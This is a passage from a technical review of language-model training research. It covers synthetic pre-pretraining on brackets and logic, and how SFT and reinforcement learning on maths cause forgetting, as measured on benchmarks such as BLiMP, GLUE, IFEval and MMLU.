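Some of the catching up may have come from code, because the text-only model first saw code during cooldown, which included 8 billion tokens of it. For the model trained on an equal mixture and then text, cooldown raised the reasoning score by 3.6% when it included code and not at all when it didn't. Differences of a point or two are also hard to interpret, since a model trained on the equal mixture scored 52.0 on reasoning after 200 billion tokens and 51.8 after 400 billion.

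### Brackets before English

Formal data can also come before English in much smaller amounts. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025), Hu, Petty and colleagues trained models on strings of brackets before any text. In their most useful language, every opening bracket must have a closing one, but the pairs may cross, as in ([{])}. Words in some sentences have similar crossing links, and nested brackets resemble clauses inside clauses.

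A model with a billion parameters was trained on about 30 million bracket tokens and then on C4. It needed 1.10 billion tokens in total to predict text as well as a model trained without brackets did after 1.63 billion, which is 33% fewer. Each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of English.

In a model with 160 million parameters, longer training on the bracket languages increased their benefit at first and then reduced it. Preparing the model with random strings, or with strings that repeat themselves, such as 123123, left it worse than with no preparation.

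Hu and colleagues believe that training on brackets prepares a model for grammar. After the English training, they removed half of the model's attention heads, the components that let it use information from earlier in the text, and kept the half that mattered most for brackets. The reduced model handled English better than one with a random half of its heads, so the model had evidently reused some of what it learned from brackets.

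Scores also improved on BLiMP, a grammar test made of pairs of sentences, although they fell on some types of grammar. In one pair, "Only Bill would ever complain" is grammatical and "Even Bill would ever complain" is not. A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a saving of 29% from a more elaborate bracket language but no gain in grammar. Its model scored 75.5% on BLiMP, compared with 75.8% for a model that had no brackets.

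### An exercise that did lasting harm

Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, repeated the bracket experiment with larger models and more text. They also tried three other exercises. Each lasted 500 steps (about a billion tokens) and came before 21 billion tokens of ordinary pre-training data.

The table shows how much each exercise changed the scores of a three-billion-parameter model, averaged over four collections of pre-training data. The second column covers ten benchmarks of reading, science and common sense. The third covers only one of the ten, LAMBADA, in which the model has to use a whole passage to predict its last word.

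| Exercise before English | Ten benchmarks | LAMBADA | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing brackets | +1.3 | +1.7 | +0.5 |
| Brackets with markers for matching pairs | +0.9 | +1.5 | +0.6 |
| Patterns in which each cell changes according to its neighbours | +1.2 | +1.4 | +1.3 |
| Removing repeated symbols | −7.2 | −11.2 | −2.3 |

In the last exercise, the model has to produce 1 2 when given 1 2 2. Training on this first lowered the benchmark average from 49.4 to about 42, even though the model then trained on about twenty times as much English. The average fell with all four collections, so an unlucky run is not a good explanation. The model had no English to forget when it did the exercise, so the damage looks more like the loss of plasticity that the arithmetic-trained BERT may have suffered.

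Yamaguchi and colleagues attribute the difference to what each exercise requires. Matching a bracket requires finding a specific earlier symbol, while removing repeats only requires keeping track of which symbols have appeared. One result supports this explanation: bracket training made models better at reproducing a list of nouns from earlier in a text in all 12 combinations of model size and data that they tried. The gain on BLiMP was larger than the score's variation during training in only one of the 12. Bracket training therefore seems to improve a model's ability to look back through a text more than it improves its grammar.

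### Formal logic before English

In *Logic Before Language* (2026), Cheng, Aletras and Valentino replaced brackets with formal proofs, arguing that proofs share more of the structure of language. Their method, Logic-PPT, starts from 247 inference rules. A program picks a conclusion, such as "Q or P", and finds a rule that could produce it. One rule derives "Q or P" from "if G then Q", "if F then P" and "G or F". The program can then look for rules that would produce those three statements, and so on for up to ten steps.

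Reversing the order gives a proof that runs from premises to conclusion. The model receives the premises, the goal and the steps so far, and must generate the next step. The program also makes copies of each proof with the symbols renamed, so the model can't rely on particular letters.

Cheng and colleagues trained a model on about 2.5 billion tokens of proofs, then discarded the parts tied to logical symbols and kept the other 220 million parameters. They added new parts for English, which brought the total to 254 million, and trained the model on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. For comparison, they trained one model on English alone and two others that began with a similar amount of different formal data.

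| Training before English | Final perplexity | Mean accuracy on 17 simple tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.18 | 77.3% |
| Procedures (removing repeats, sorting, combining sets) | 11.09 | 76.8% |
| Bracket languages | 11.07 | 80.3% |
| Formal logic | 11.07 | 87.4% |

All three kinds of formal data slightly improved the prediction of English. The model that began with procedures did not show the damage that Yamaguchi and colleagues found, perhaps because removing repeats was only one of its three exercises, or because it was trained on five times as much text afterwards. The formal data here also came to under 3% of the English that followed, even though the total amount looks large. For the longest bracket training that Hu and colleagues gave their small model, the figure was about 40%.

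The ten-point lead on the simple tasks is less certain than it looks. From a suite of 130 tasks, Cheng and colleagues kept the 17 on which at least one model with formal training reached 80%, so a task on which only the ordinary model did well would have been left out. One of the 17 has a single question, which can change the average by 5.9 points if all tasks count equally, and two others have six questions each. Each model also had only one full training run.

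The best evidence for a real gain comes from two tasks on word forms, such as turning "run" into "running" and "child" into "children". Those tasks have 344 examples, and the logic-trained model beat the next best model by at least 5.5 points.

Cheng and colleagues wanted to give a model a better start for learning English, not to make it good at logic. They did not test whether the finished model could reason better, and it no longer had the parts that read and wrote logical symbols. Anyone who wanted to use it for formal proofs would have to train it on them again.

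### BLiMP as a check on grammar

The four models barely differed on BLiMP. All reached about 80% within 10 to 25 billion tokens of English and stayed there for the rest of training, while their scores on the simple tasks kept rising. Researchers would have concluded from BLiMP alone that training on logic first made no difference, but they might have concluded from the 17 tasks alone that it improved English across the board.

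A test whose scores stop improving a quarter of the way through training can't show what models learn later. It can still detect harm, since a model scoring 80% could drop much lower. But BLiMP measures only one kind of harm. Removing repeated symbols lowered the scores of Yamaguchi and colleagues' models by 11.2 points on predicting the last word of a passage, but by only 2.3 on BLiMP. Both sentences in a BLiMP pair are short, so a model that can't use earlier parts of a text may still do well.

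BLiMP scores can also swing widely during training. In one of Yamaguchi and colleagues' longer runs, the bracket-trained model was 10.3 points behind the ordinary model after 42 billion tokens but only 1.2 behind after 63 billion. In another, it was 15.5 points behind on BLiMP at the last checkpoint but 1.6 ahead on the ten benchmarks. Measuring at only one checkpoint could therefore make it look as if the model had lost much of its grammatical ability. Averaging over several checkpoints, as they did in their main experiments, makes this mistake less likely.

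BLiMP could still be useful alongside CoLA because it needs no fine-tuning. If a model does well on BLiMP and scores zero on CoLA, its grammar is probably intact and the fine-tuning has failed. A low BLiMP score is harder to interpret, since the model may have grammatical knowledge that fine-tuning would bring back. Neither of the arithmetic studies on BERT and DistilBERT reported such a test.

### How far do these results carry?

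The evidence that the mixture matters is stronger than the evidence for any particular order. Aryabumi and colleagues found that knowledge declined steadily as the share of code rose, and Petty and colleagues found a similar decline with different data and five seeds. The benefits of putting code first largely disappeared after cooldown. Training on brackets gave a small but more durable gain, though the harm from the wrong exercise was far larger than the gains from the right ones.

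All of these models are small by current standards. Aryabumi and colleagues found the same ranking of recipes before cooldown in models with 2.8 billion parameters. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested models with up to seven billion parameters. At that size, the average gain from brackets was 0.6 points, compared with 1.3 in a three-billion-parameter model trained on the same data. The larger model was trained on only about 11 tokens per parameter, a third as many as the smaller one, and its gain from brackets was greatest at the last checkpoint.

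Large developers often train on tens of trillions of tokens and can usually add code without removing text, which avoids the harm of training on less English. A larger model should also have more capacity to learn both. The second series by Petty and colleagues is therefore the better guide for these developers, although its models had only 374 million parameters.

Hu, Cheng, Yamaguchi and their respective colleagues did not fine-tune their models on GLUE, but Yamaguchi and colleagues have released theirs, including the ones damaged by removing repeats. Fine-tuning those on CoLA and MNLI would show whether GLUE detects a seven-point loss of general ability that barely affects scores on a grammar test.

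## Do today's large reasoning models show the same trade-off?

Training a large language model to reason can still lower its scores on other tasks. The drops are clearest on tests where the model has to write a reply in a required format, while scores on multiple-choice tests change much less. Reinforcement learning has usually lowered these scores less than training on worked solutions, though at least part of that difference seems to come from the learning rate. The main studies don't use GLUE, and few of their tests have much to do with grammar.

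### How the tests changed

Researchers can test large generative models on GLUE without the fine-tuning that encoders need. They write each question as a prompt, sometimes after a few solved examples, and score the reply. GLUE has also become too easy to be useful for ranking the best models.

Broad collections of exam questions and puzzles replaced GLUE. The best known is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. BIG-Bench Hard gathers tasks on which earlier models did worse than people. IFEval has more than 500 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as putting a title in double angle brackets. Some researchers also measure the loss on held-out text, which requires no questions.

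Jiao, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Self-supervised Logic-enhanced Training for Large Language Models*, used the newer tests to check a form of logic training called LogicLLM. It adapts MERIt to models that write text, using the same direct and indirect links between names in Wikipedia articles. In one example, a sentence reports that the painter Everdingen travelled to Norway and Sweden, while two others describe his sketches of Norway and his drawings of western Sweden. The model reads one version and has to write the other. To prevent forgetting, half of every training batch came from the kind of data the model had last trained on.

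The table shows scores before and after this training. The smallest model has three billion parameters and the largest 33 billion.

| Model | ReClor (logic) | RACE (reading) | MMLU, five examples | BIG-Bench Hard, a few examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.3 → 31.0 | 32.3 → 37.9 | 36.2 → 36.6 | 30.4 → 30.8 |
| LLaMA-13B | 33.5 → 36.3 | 54.5 → 55.6 | 46.7 → 47.3 | 34.7 → 35.0 |
| LLaMA-33B | 50.3 → 54.4 | 68.1 → 68.1 | 58.3 → 58.3 | – |
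| FLAN-T5-3B | 52.5 → 54.1 | – | – | 40.2 → 41.2 |
| FLAN-T5-11B | 59.9 → 61.1 | – | – | 42.6 → 36.2 |

Jiao and colleagues conclude that the training does not compromise general language understanding. The table supports this for the LLaMA models, but the larger FLAN-T5 lost 6.4 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a drop missing from the paper's abstract. The same model improved from 43.0 to 44.1 when the prompt contained no solved examples, so the training probably made it worse at using examples but left most of its knowledge intact.

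The RACE scores depend heavily on the prompt. Jiao and colleagues measured 32.3 for the original LLaMA-7B, but the figures in LLaMA's own paper average 51.0. For LLaMA-33B, they measured 68.1, while the LLaMA paper's figures average 52.9. These gaps of 15 points or more, for the same models on the same test, are far larger than any effect of the logic training. Guessing on RACE scores about 25, so LLaMA-7B's gain of 5.6 points after that training may only mean that it became more likely to name one of the options.

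For detecting forgetting, prompting has an advantage over fine-tuning because it tests the model as people will use it. The newer tests also cover writing and factual knowledge, but they largely omit grammar. A low score may also only mean that the model gave a good answer in a form the scoring program did not expect. The closest thing to a GLUE task in most of the newer suites is WinoGrande, a large set of pronoun puzzles like those used to build WNLI.

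### What does maths training do to other abilities?

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open 14-billion-parameter model, in several ways on the same set of about 47,000 maths problems.

For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the researchers had a larger model write solutions, kept those with the right final answer, and trained Qwen to reproduce them. They did this once with solutions that included long stretches of thinking aloud and once with solutions that did not. For reinforcement learning (RL), Qwen itself wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and training made the correct ones more likely.

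The table shows accuracy in per cent. Its averages are recalculated from the individual scores, because two of the printed averages for the other reasoning tests do not match those scores.

| Test | Before | SFT, thinking aloud | SFT, no thinking aloud | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, average of four tests | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, average of four | 30.2 | 45.3 | 44.1 | 51.0 |
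| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| CoQA (conversation about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

The RL model scored highest on every measure and declined on none. Both SFT models improved at maths and reasoning but lost more than 25 points on IFEval and nearly all of their HaluEval score. Huan and colleagues conclude that SFT on maths often makes a model lose general abilities, while RL preserves them.

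They also tested more than 20 reasoning models trained by other developers. For each model, they divided its average gain or loss on the last four tests by its gain in maths. The result was negative for all nine SFT models they list and positive for five of the six RL models.

That ratio can mislead, because a large gain in maths makes a loss elsewhere look small. LIMO-32B, trained with SFT, and DAPO-Qwen-32B, trained with RL, have almost the same ratio (−6.7% and −6.8%) and almost the same score on one hard maths contest (56.7 and 57.0). But LIMO's average on the four general tests fell by about three points, while DAPO's fell by 14, and DAPO's IFEval score dropped from 83.8 to 59.8. The ratios are similar despite this because DAPO started from a much lower maths score and so gained more.

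Another difference in starting points is that most of the SFT models began as chat models that already followed instructions well, while most of the RL models began as base models that did not. OpenThinker2-7B, an SFT model, fell from 80.0 to 47.7 on IFEval, while SimpleRL-7B, an RL model, rose from 47.4 to 48.4. Their final scores were nearly the same, but the SFT model had further to fall because it started much higher.

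### Lost ability or the wrong form of answer?

A model that scores low on IFEval may still understand instructions. Huan and colleagues also tested Qwen3-14B, the finished model that Qwen's developers made from the same base. It can write out its reasoning before answering or answer directly, using the same parameters in both cases.

| Test | SFT on maths, thinking aloud | Qwen3-14B, thinking aloud | Qwen3-14B, replying directly |
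|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 42.3 | 42.9 | 90.5 |
| CoQA | 1.7 | 2.6 | 44.1 |
| HaluEval | 2.3 | 5.5 | 70.7 |
| MC-TACO | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.9 |

One model's IFEval score drops from 90.5 to 42.9 when it writes out its thinking, presumably because the scoring program treats the thinking as part of the reply. On three of the four tests, the maths-trained model scores much like an undamaged model in thinking mode. Its MC-TACO score is 28 points lower than Qwen3-14B's, which is better evidence of real damage.

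This explanation fits the other SFT model less well. Its training solutions contained no long thinking, and it kept its MC-TACO score, yet it did just as badly on IFEval. It may have learned to write out a worked solution to every request, or it may really have become worse at following instructions. Scoring only the final reply would help distinguish between these possibilities.

One of the paper's examples shows both problems. The prompt asks for a resignation email and tells the model to repeat the request before writing anything else. The SFT model breaks this rule by first discussing what the user wants, then repeats itself for thousands of tokens and never writes the email. The RL model writes a sensible email, although it also fails to put the title in the required double angle brackets.

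A difference in learning rates also weakens the comparison between SFT and RL. Huan and colleagues used a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT, 50 times the 10⁻⁶ they used for RL. The two methods usually need different rates, but high learning rates are also a known cause of forgetting.

### RL's Razor

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, offer a reason why RL should cause less forgetting at any learning rate. A new task usually has many solutions, and they argue that RL tends to find one close to what the model already does.

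Suppose a question has two acceptable answers, B and C. Before training, the model gives B 30% of the time, C 10% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. RL trains the model on its own answers and makes the right ones more likely. If RL only eliminated the wrong answers, B would still be three times as common as C. SFT on the answers of a teacher who always writes C pulls the model towards C, which it rarely chose before. The last column of the table shows how far each trained model has moved, using the same KL divergence as the replay experiments but with the old and new models swapped.

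| | B | C | Wrong | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0 |
| After RL | 75% | 25% | 0% | 0.92 |
| After SFT on C | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2.30 |

Both trained models are always right, but the SFT model is much further from the original. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that a model that is never wrong diverges least from the original when it keeps only the original's correct answers, in their old proportions. They also prove that a simplified form of RL ends at the closest correct solution the model can represent.

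In their main experiments, they trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on maths, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They tried dozens of settings for each method and compared the best trade-offs each could reach. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU, IFEval and WinoGrande. These scores hardly changed as the model learned with RL, but fell substantially with SFT, most of all when the model was trained on maths, where even a small gain came with a sharp loss.

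To find out what predicts forgetting, the researchers used a network small enough to train many times. It had to show whether a handwritten digit was odd or even by naming any digit of the same parity. They measured forgetting by testing how well it still recognised pictures of clothing, which it had learned earlier. The KL divergence on the digit task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The size of the parameter change explained only 34%, or 58% when weighted by Fisher information as in EWC. In the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%.

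Two further tests suggest that the answers used for training matter more than the training method. In the digit task, the researchers used SFT with the correct labels closest to the network's existing outputs, and the network forgot less than it did with RL. SFT on answers generated by an RL-trained model gave the same trade-off as RL.

Unlike SFT, RL also learns from wrong answers, which could instead explain why it causes less forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues tested a version of RL that ignores the model's wrong answers, and it caused as little forgetting as ordinary RL. They also tested an SFT-like method that trains the model to avoid another model's wrong answers, and it caused about as much forgetting as SFT. This evidence suggests that practising on its own answers protects the model from forgetting.

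### Is distance from the old model the right explanation?

Other researchers have confirmed that RL causes less forgetting than SFT, but found a weaker link with KL divergence. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports smaller losses and smaller divergences with RL, but the correlation between divergence and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets was 0.52. In a linear relationship, that explains about 27% of the variation, well below 71%. A larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting.

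*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) compared several ways of teaching models new facts. On one dataset, models with a larger divergence had lost more of their ability to do mathematics and follow instructions. On the other, a set of biomedical questions, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was often negative. Each correlation is based on only six runs, so neither result is strong.

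The account also does not explain why a change on one task should harm another. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) suggests an explanation for a simple classifier. Demonstrations carry a style as well as a meaning, and a model that learns to match the style of a new task can shift the boundary between meanings that it learned earlier. The model can forget in this way even if every demonstration is correct. The proof does not establish that the same happens in a large network, but it is consistent with the behaviour of the SFT models that began every reply by thinking aloud.

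RL does not always preserve general abilities either. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes both images and text, lost 7% on a perception test after RL that rewarded only reasoning. Given this result and DAPO's 24-point loss on IFEval, RL should not be assumed harmless without testing.

### How much comes from the learning rate?

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) make the most direct challenge in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*. They argue that much of the forgetting blamed on SFT occurs because researchers choose the training settings that score highest on the new task. Several settings often score almost equally well on that task but differ greatly in how much of the model's earlier ability they erase.

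In one experiment, researchers trained the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to use software tools. Compared with the best setting for the new task, a lower learning rate with smaller batches scored 1.03 points lower on that task, a difference of one question out of 97, but kept 9.27 points more of the model's earlier abilities, averaged over nine categories.

Joshi and colleagues then chose the settings by adding the gain on the new task to the change in earlier abilities. They compared ordinary SFT with self-distillation, in which the model writes its own answers and a copy of the model that has seen the correct solution guides each word. Self-distillation is not RL, but it also trains the model on its own answers, which is the feature Shenfeld and colleagues consider decisive.

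| New task | SFT: gain | SFT: earlier abilities lost | Self-distillation: gain | Self-distillation: earlier abilities lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| US bar exam | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

SFT does about as well as self-distillation on chemistry and tool use. It does clearly worse on the bar exam, and the gap widens when less forgetting is allowed. When forgetting was limited to three points, SFT gained 7.3 points on the exam and self-distillation gained 18.5. A careful choice of learning rate therefore removes much, but not all, of the difference between the methods.

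Joshi and colleagues compared SFT with actual RL only once, on a Llama model trained to answer MMLU questions. With gentler settings, SFT matched RL on the new task with essentially no loss elsewhere. Shenfeld and colleagues tried many settings, so one badly chosen learning rate cannot explain their result, but they used a smaller model and the two groups may have searched different ranges.

Most of the losses in the Joshi experiments came in tests of code, mathematics, following instructions and refusing harmful requests, where the model writes its answer. Scores on MMLU, HellaSwag, TruthfulQA and WinoGrande, where it chooses among fixed options, stayed comparatively stable. A paper that uses only multiple-choice tests can therefore miss most of the damage. For example, *What Should SFT Learn?* (2026) reports that a modified form of SFT on maths changed a model's average on four general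 benchmarks from 56.1% to 55.9%. All four are multiple-choice, so the result suggests that knowledge and common sense held up but doesn't show whether the model's written answers got worse.

### Counting forgotten answers one by one

An average score can stay the same while a model forgets some things and learns others. Harmon and colleagues therefore counted the questions that a model answered correctly before training and wrongly afterwards. They did this for almost 30 combinations of model and training, on 12 benchmarks.

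Some apparent forgetting is only luck. On a test with *k* options, a model that does not know an answer sometimes guesses right the first time and wrong the second. If accuracy is *a* before training and *a′* afterwards, the expected share of such cases is

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a}{k-1}\,(1-a')$$

Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, with no new right answers. The model got 20% wrong at first, so about a third as many again, 6.7%, were lucky guesses. Multiplying by the 30% it gets wrong afterwards gives two points of forgetting from luck, which leaves eight of the ten. (Harmon and colleagues give about six for this example, which does not follow from their formula.)

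The correction does not account for noise from the randomness in how the models produced their answers. A model that can answer a question correctly, but not reliably, may get it right on one attempt and wrong on the next without any training in between. Testing the original model twice would show how often this happens.

Reasoning training that started from a base model produced large gains in maths and logic. It caused little forgetting in most areas, but moderate forgetting of general knowledge and a large amount on questions about culture. Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct was an exception, with considerable forgetting in many areas. Continued pre-training on code or maths caused low to moderate forgetting, which was greater for maths and somewhat less in larger models.

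Harmon and colleagues did not separate SFT from RL in the reasoning results, because the two looked similar. That is hard to reconcile with the gap Huan and colleagues found between the two, unless much of that gap came from the form of the answers. Harmon and colleagues asked every model to reason before answering, allowed up to 32,000 tokens in most cases, and used a fixed multiple-choice format, so a model that always writes out its reasoning would not score lower for doing so.

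The models trained on code did have a problem with the form of their answers. When asked who was president of the United States, such a model might reply and then add a program, with the answer somewhere in it. Including a few solved examples in the prompt reduced the problem, so the models still had the knowledge.

Forgetting can also occur within the subject that a model is practising. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, found that models forget how to solve some problems even as RL raises their average score. A common form of RL compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same question. If all of them are correct, the comparison gives the model nothing to learn from, so it can forget that problem while practising others. Qin and colleagues bring solved problems back for review before the model forgets them. This raised average accuracy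 by 3.8 points over standard RL across eight tests that combine images and text.

### Keeping ordinary text in reinforcement learning

If a model forgets because it is no longer trained on ordinary text, researchers could add some to the RL stage. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, using a model with 124 million parameters. They pre-trained it on 20 billion tokens and taught it to solve puzzles about which person lives on which floor of a tower. The clues refer to people indirectly, as in "the best friend of the person on the highest floor".

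Each RL update used 512 of the model's own answers and either 8 or 32 worked solutions. In half of the runs, the researchers also added pre-training data containing about a tenth as many tokens as the worked solutions. If the model's own answers were about as long as the worked solutions, the added text made up less than 1% of each update.

The table shows the loss on held-out text and the average score on five general benchmarks, with and without the added text. The harder setting has more people in the tower and twice as many updates. Each score is an average over two seeds.

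| Puzzles | Tokens of worked solutions before RL | Worked solutions per update | Text loss, without → with | General average, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 534 million | 8 | 2.570 → 2.542 | 41.66 → 42.13 |
| Standard | 534 million | 32 | 2.575 → 2.535 | 41.65 → 41.98 |
| Standard | 2.14 billion | 8 | 2.572 → 2.545 | 41.93 → 42.08 |
| Standard | 2.14 billion | 32 | 2.571 → 2.537 | 42.01 → 41.85 |
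| Harder | 534 million | 8 | 2.613 → 2.546 | 41.60 → 42.25 |
| Harder | 534 million | 32 | 2.617 → 2.537 | 41.24 → 41.90 |
| Harder | 2.14 billion | 8 | 2.605 → 2.549 | 41.63 → 42.00 |
| Harder | 2.14 billion | 32 | 2.601 → 2.539 | 41.67 → 41.95 |

The text loss fell by 0.03 to 0.08 in all eight configurations, so the model gave the correct next token a roughly 3% to 8% higher probability. The general average rose in seven of the eight, but every change was below 0.7 points, and two seeds are too few to distinguish changes that small from chance.

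Adding the text lowered both the model's accuracy on the puzzles and its chance of solving a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts in most comparisons. The experiment does not show why such a small addition had this effect, but a model this small may not have the capacity to handle both the puzzles and the text well.

The trade-off was smaller in a larger experiment. Song and colleagues trained a 760-million-parameter model on maths with RL, devoting up to 5% of the tokens to a mixture of web text, mathematics, code and worked reasoning. Even the smallest share reduced the loss on similar held-out text below its pre-RL value, whereas conventional training in separate stages raised it. Maths accuracy barely changed. Programming accuracy fell as the share of text grew, but improved when the researchers stopped adding text halfway through.

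They also tried replacing the added text with a penalty on KL divergence from the original model. A stronger penalty limited the rise in text loss, but the strongest one substantially reduced accuracy in maths. No penalty they tried did as well overall as adding text, which appears to be the more efficient safeguard, at least for a model of this size.

Reasoning data can also be added earlier, during pre-training. In the puzzle experiments, Song and colleagues added up to 2.14 billion tokens of worked solutions to roughly the last fifth of pre-training, without removing any web text. These models did about as well on held-out text and the general benchmarks as a model trained only on web text. Training on the solutions in a separate stage after pre-training raised the loss on held-out text and lowered the benchmark average. The best model trained on the mixture also solved more puzzles after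 RL.

### How far do the encoder results carry over?

The collapse of BERT and DistilBERT is a poor guide to how learning maths affects a large model today, because those encoders trained for dozens of passes on sums that contained no words. Qwen trained for about one and a half passes on maths problems and solutions written mostly in English sentences. The encoders trained on sentences containing "therefore" and "although" are a closer precedent, and they lost almost nothing on GLUE.

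The importance of the learning rate carries over better to today's large reasoning models. Joshi and colleagues' results agree with what Rofin and colleagues found in smaller generative models, and strengthen the suspicion that a lower learning rate would have reduced the damage to BERT.

Size alone does not prevent forgetting. Harmon and colleagues found somewhat less forgetting in larger models, but Joshi and colleagues still caused catastrophic forgetting in a 14-billion-parameter model by using aggressive settings. The models in these studies have at most about 40 billion parameters, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they do not know whether their rule holds for the largest models.

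In the newer studies, as in the older ones, it is hard to tell whether a model has lost an ability or only failed to show it. A very low MNLI score for BERT probably meant that fine-tuning had failed, and a very low HaluEval score for Qwen may mean that the scoring program could not find the answer. GLUE could help, since fine-tuning would remove the differences in format. Researchers could fine-tune the base model and each of the SFT models from the maths experiment on a few hundred examples from CoLA and MNLI, then compare the scores. Matching scores would mean that the maths training had changed how Qwen replies but left its English largely intact.
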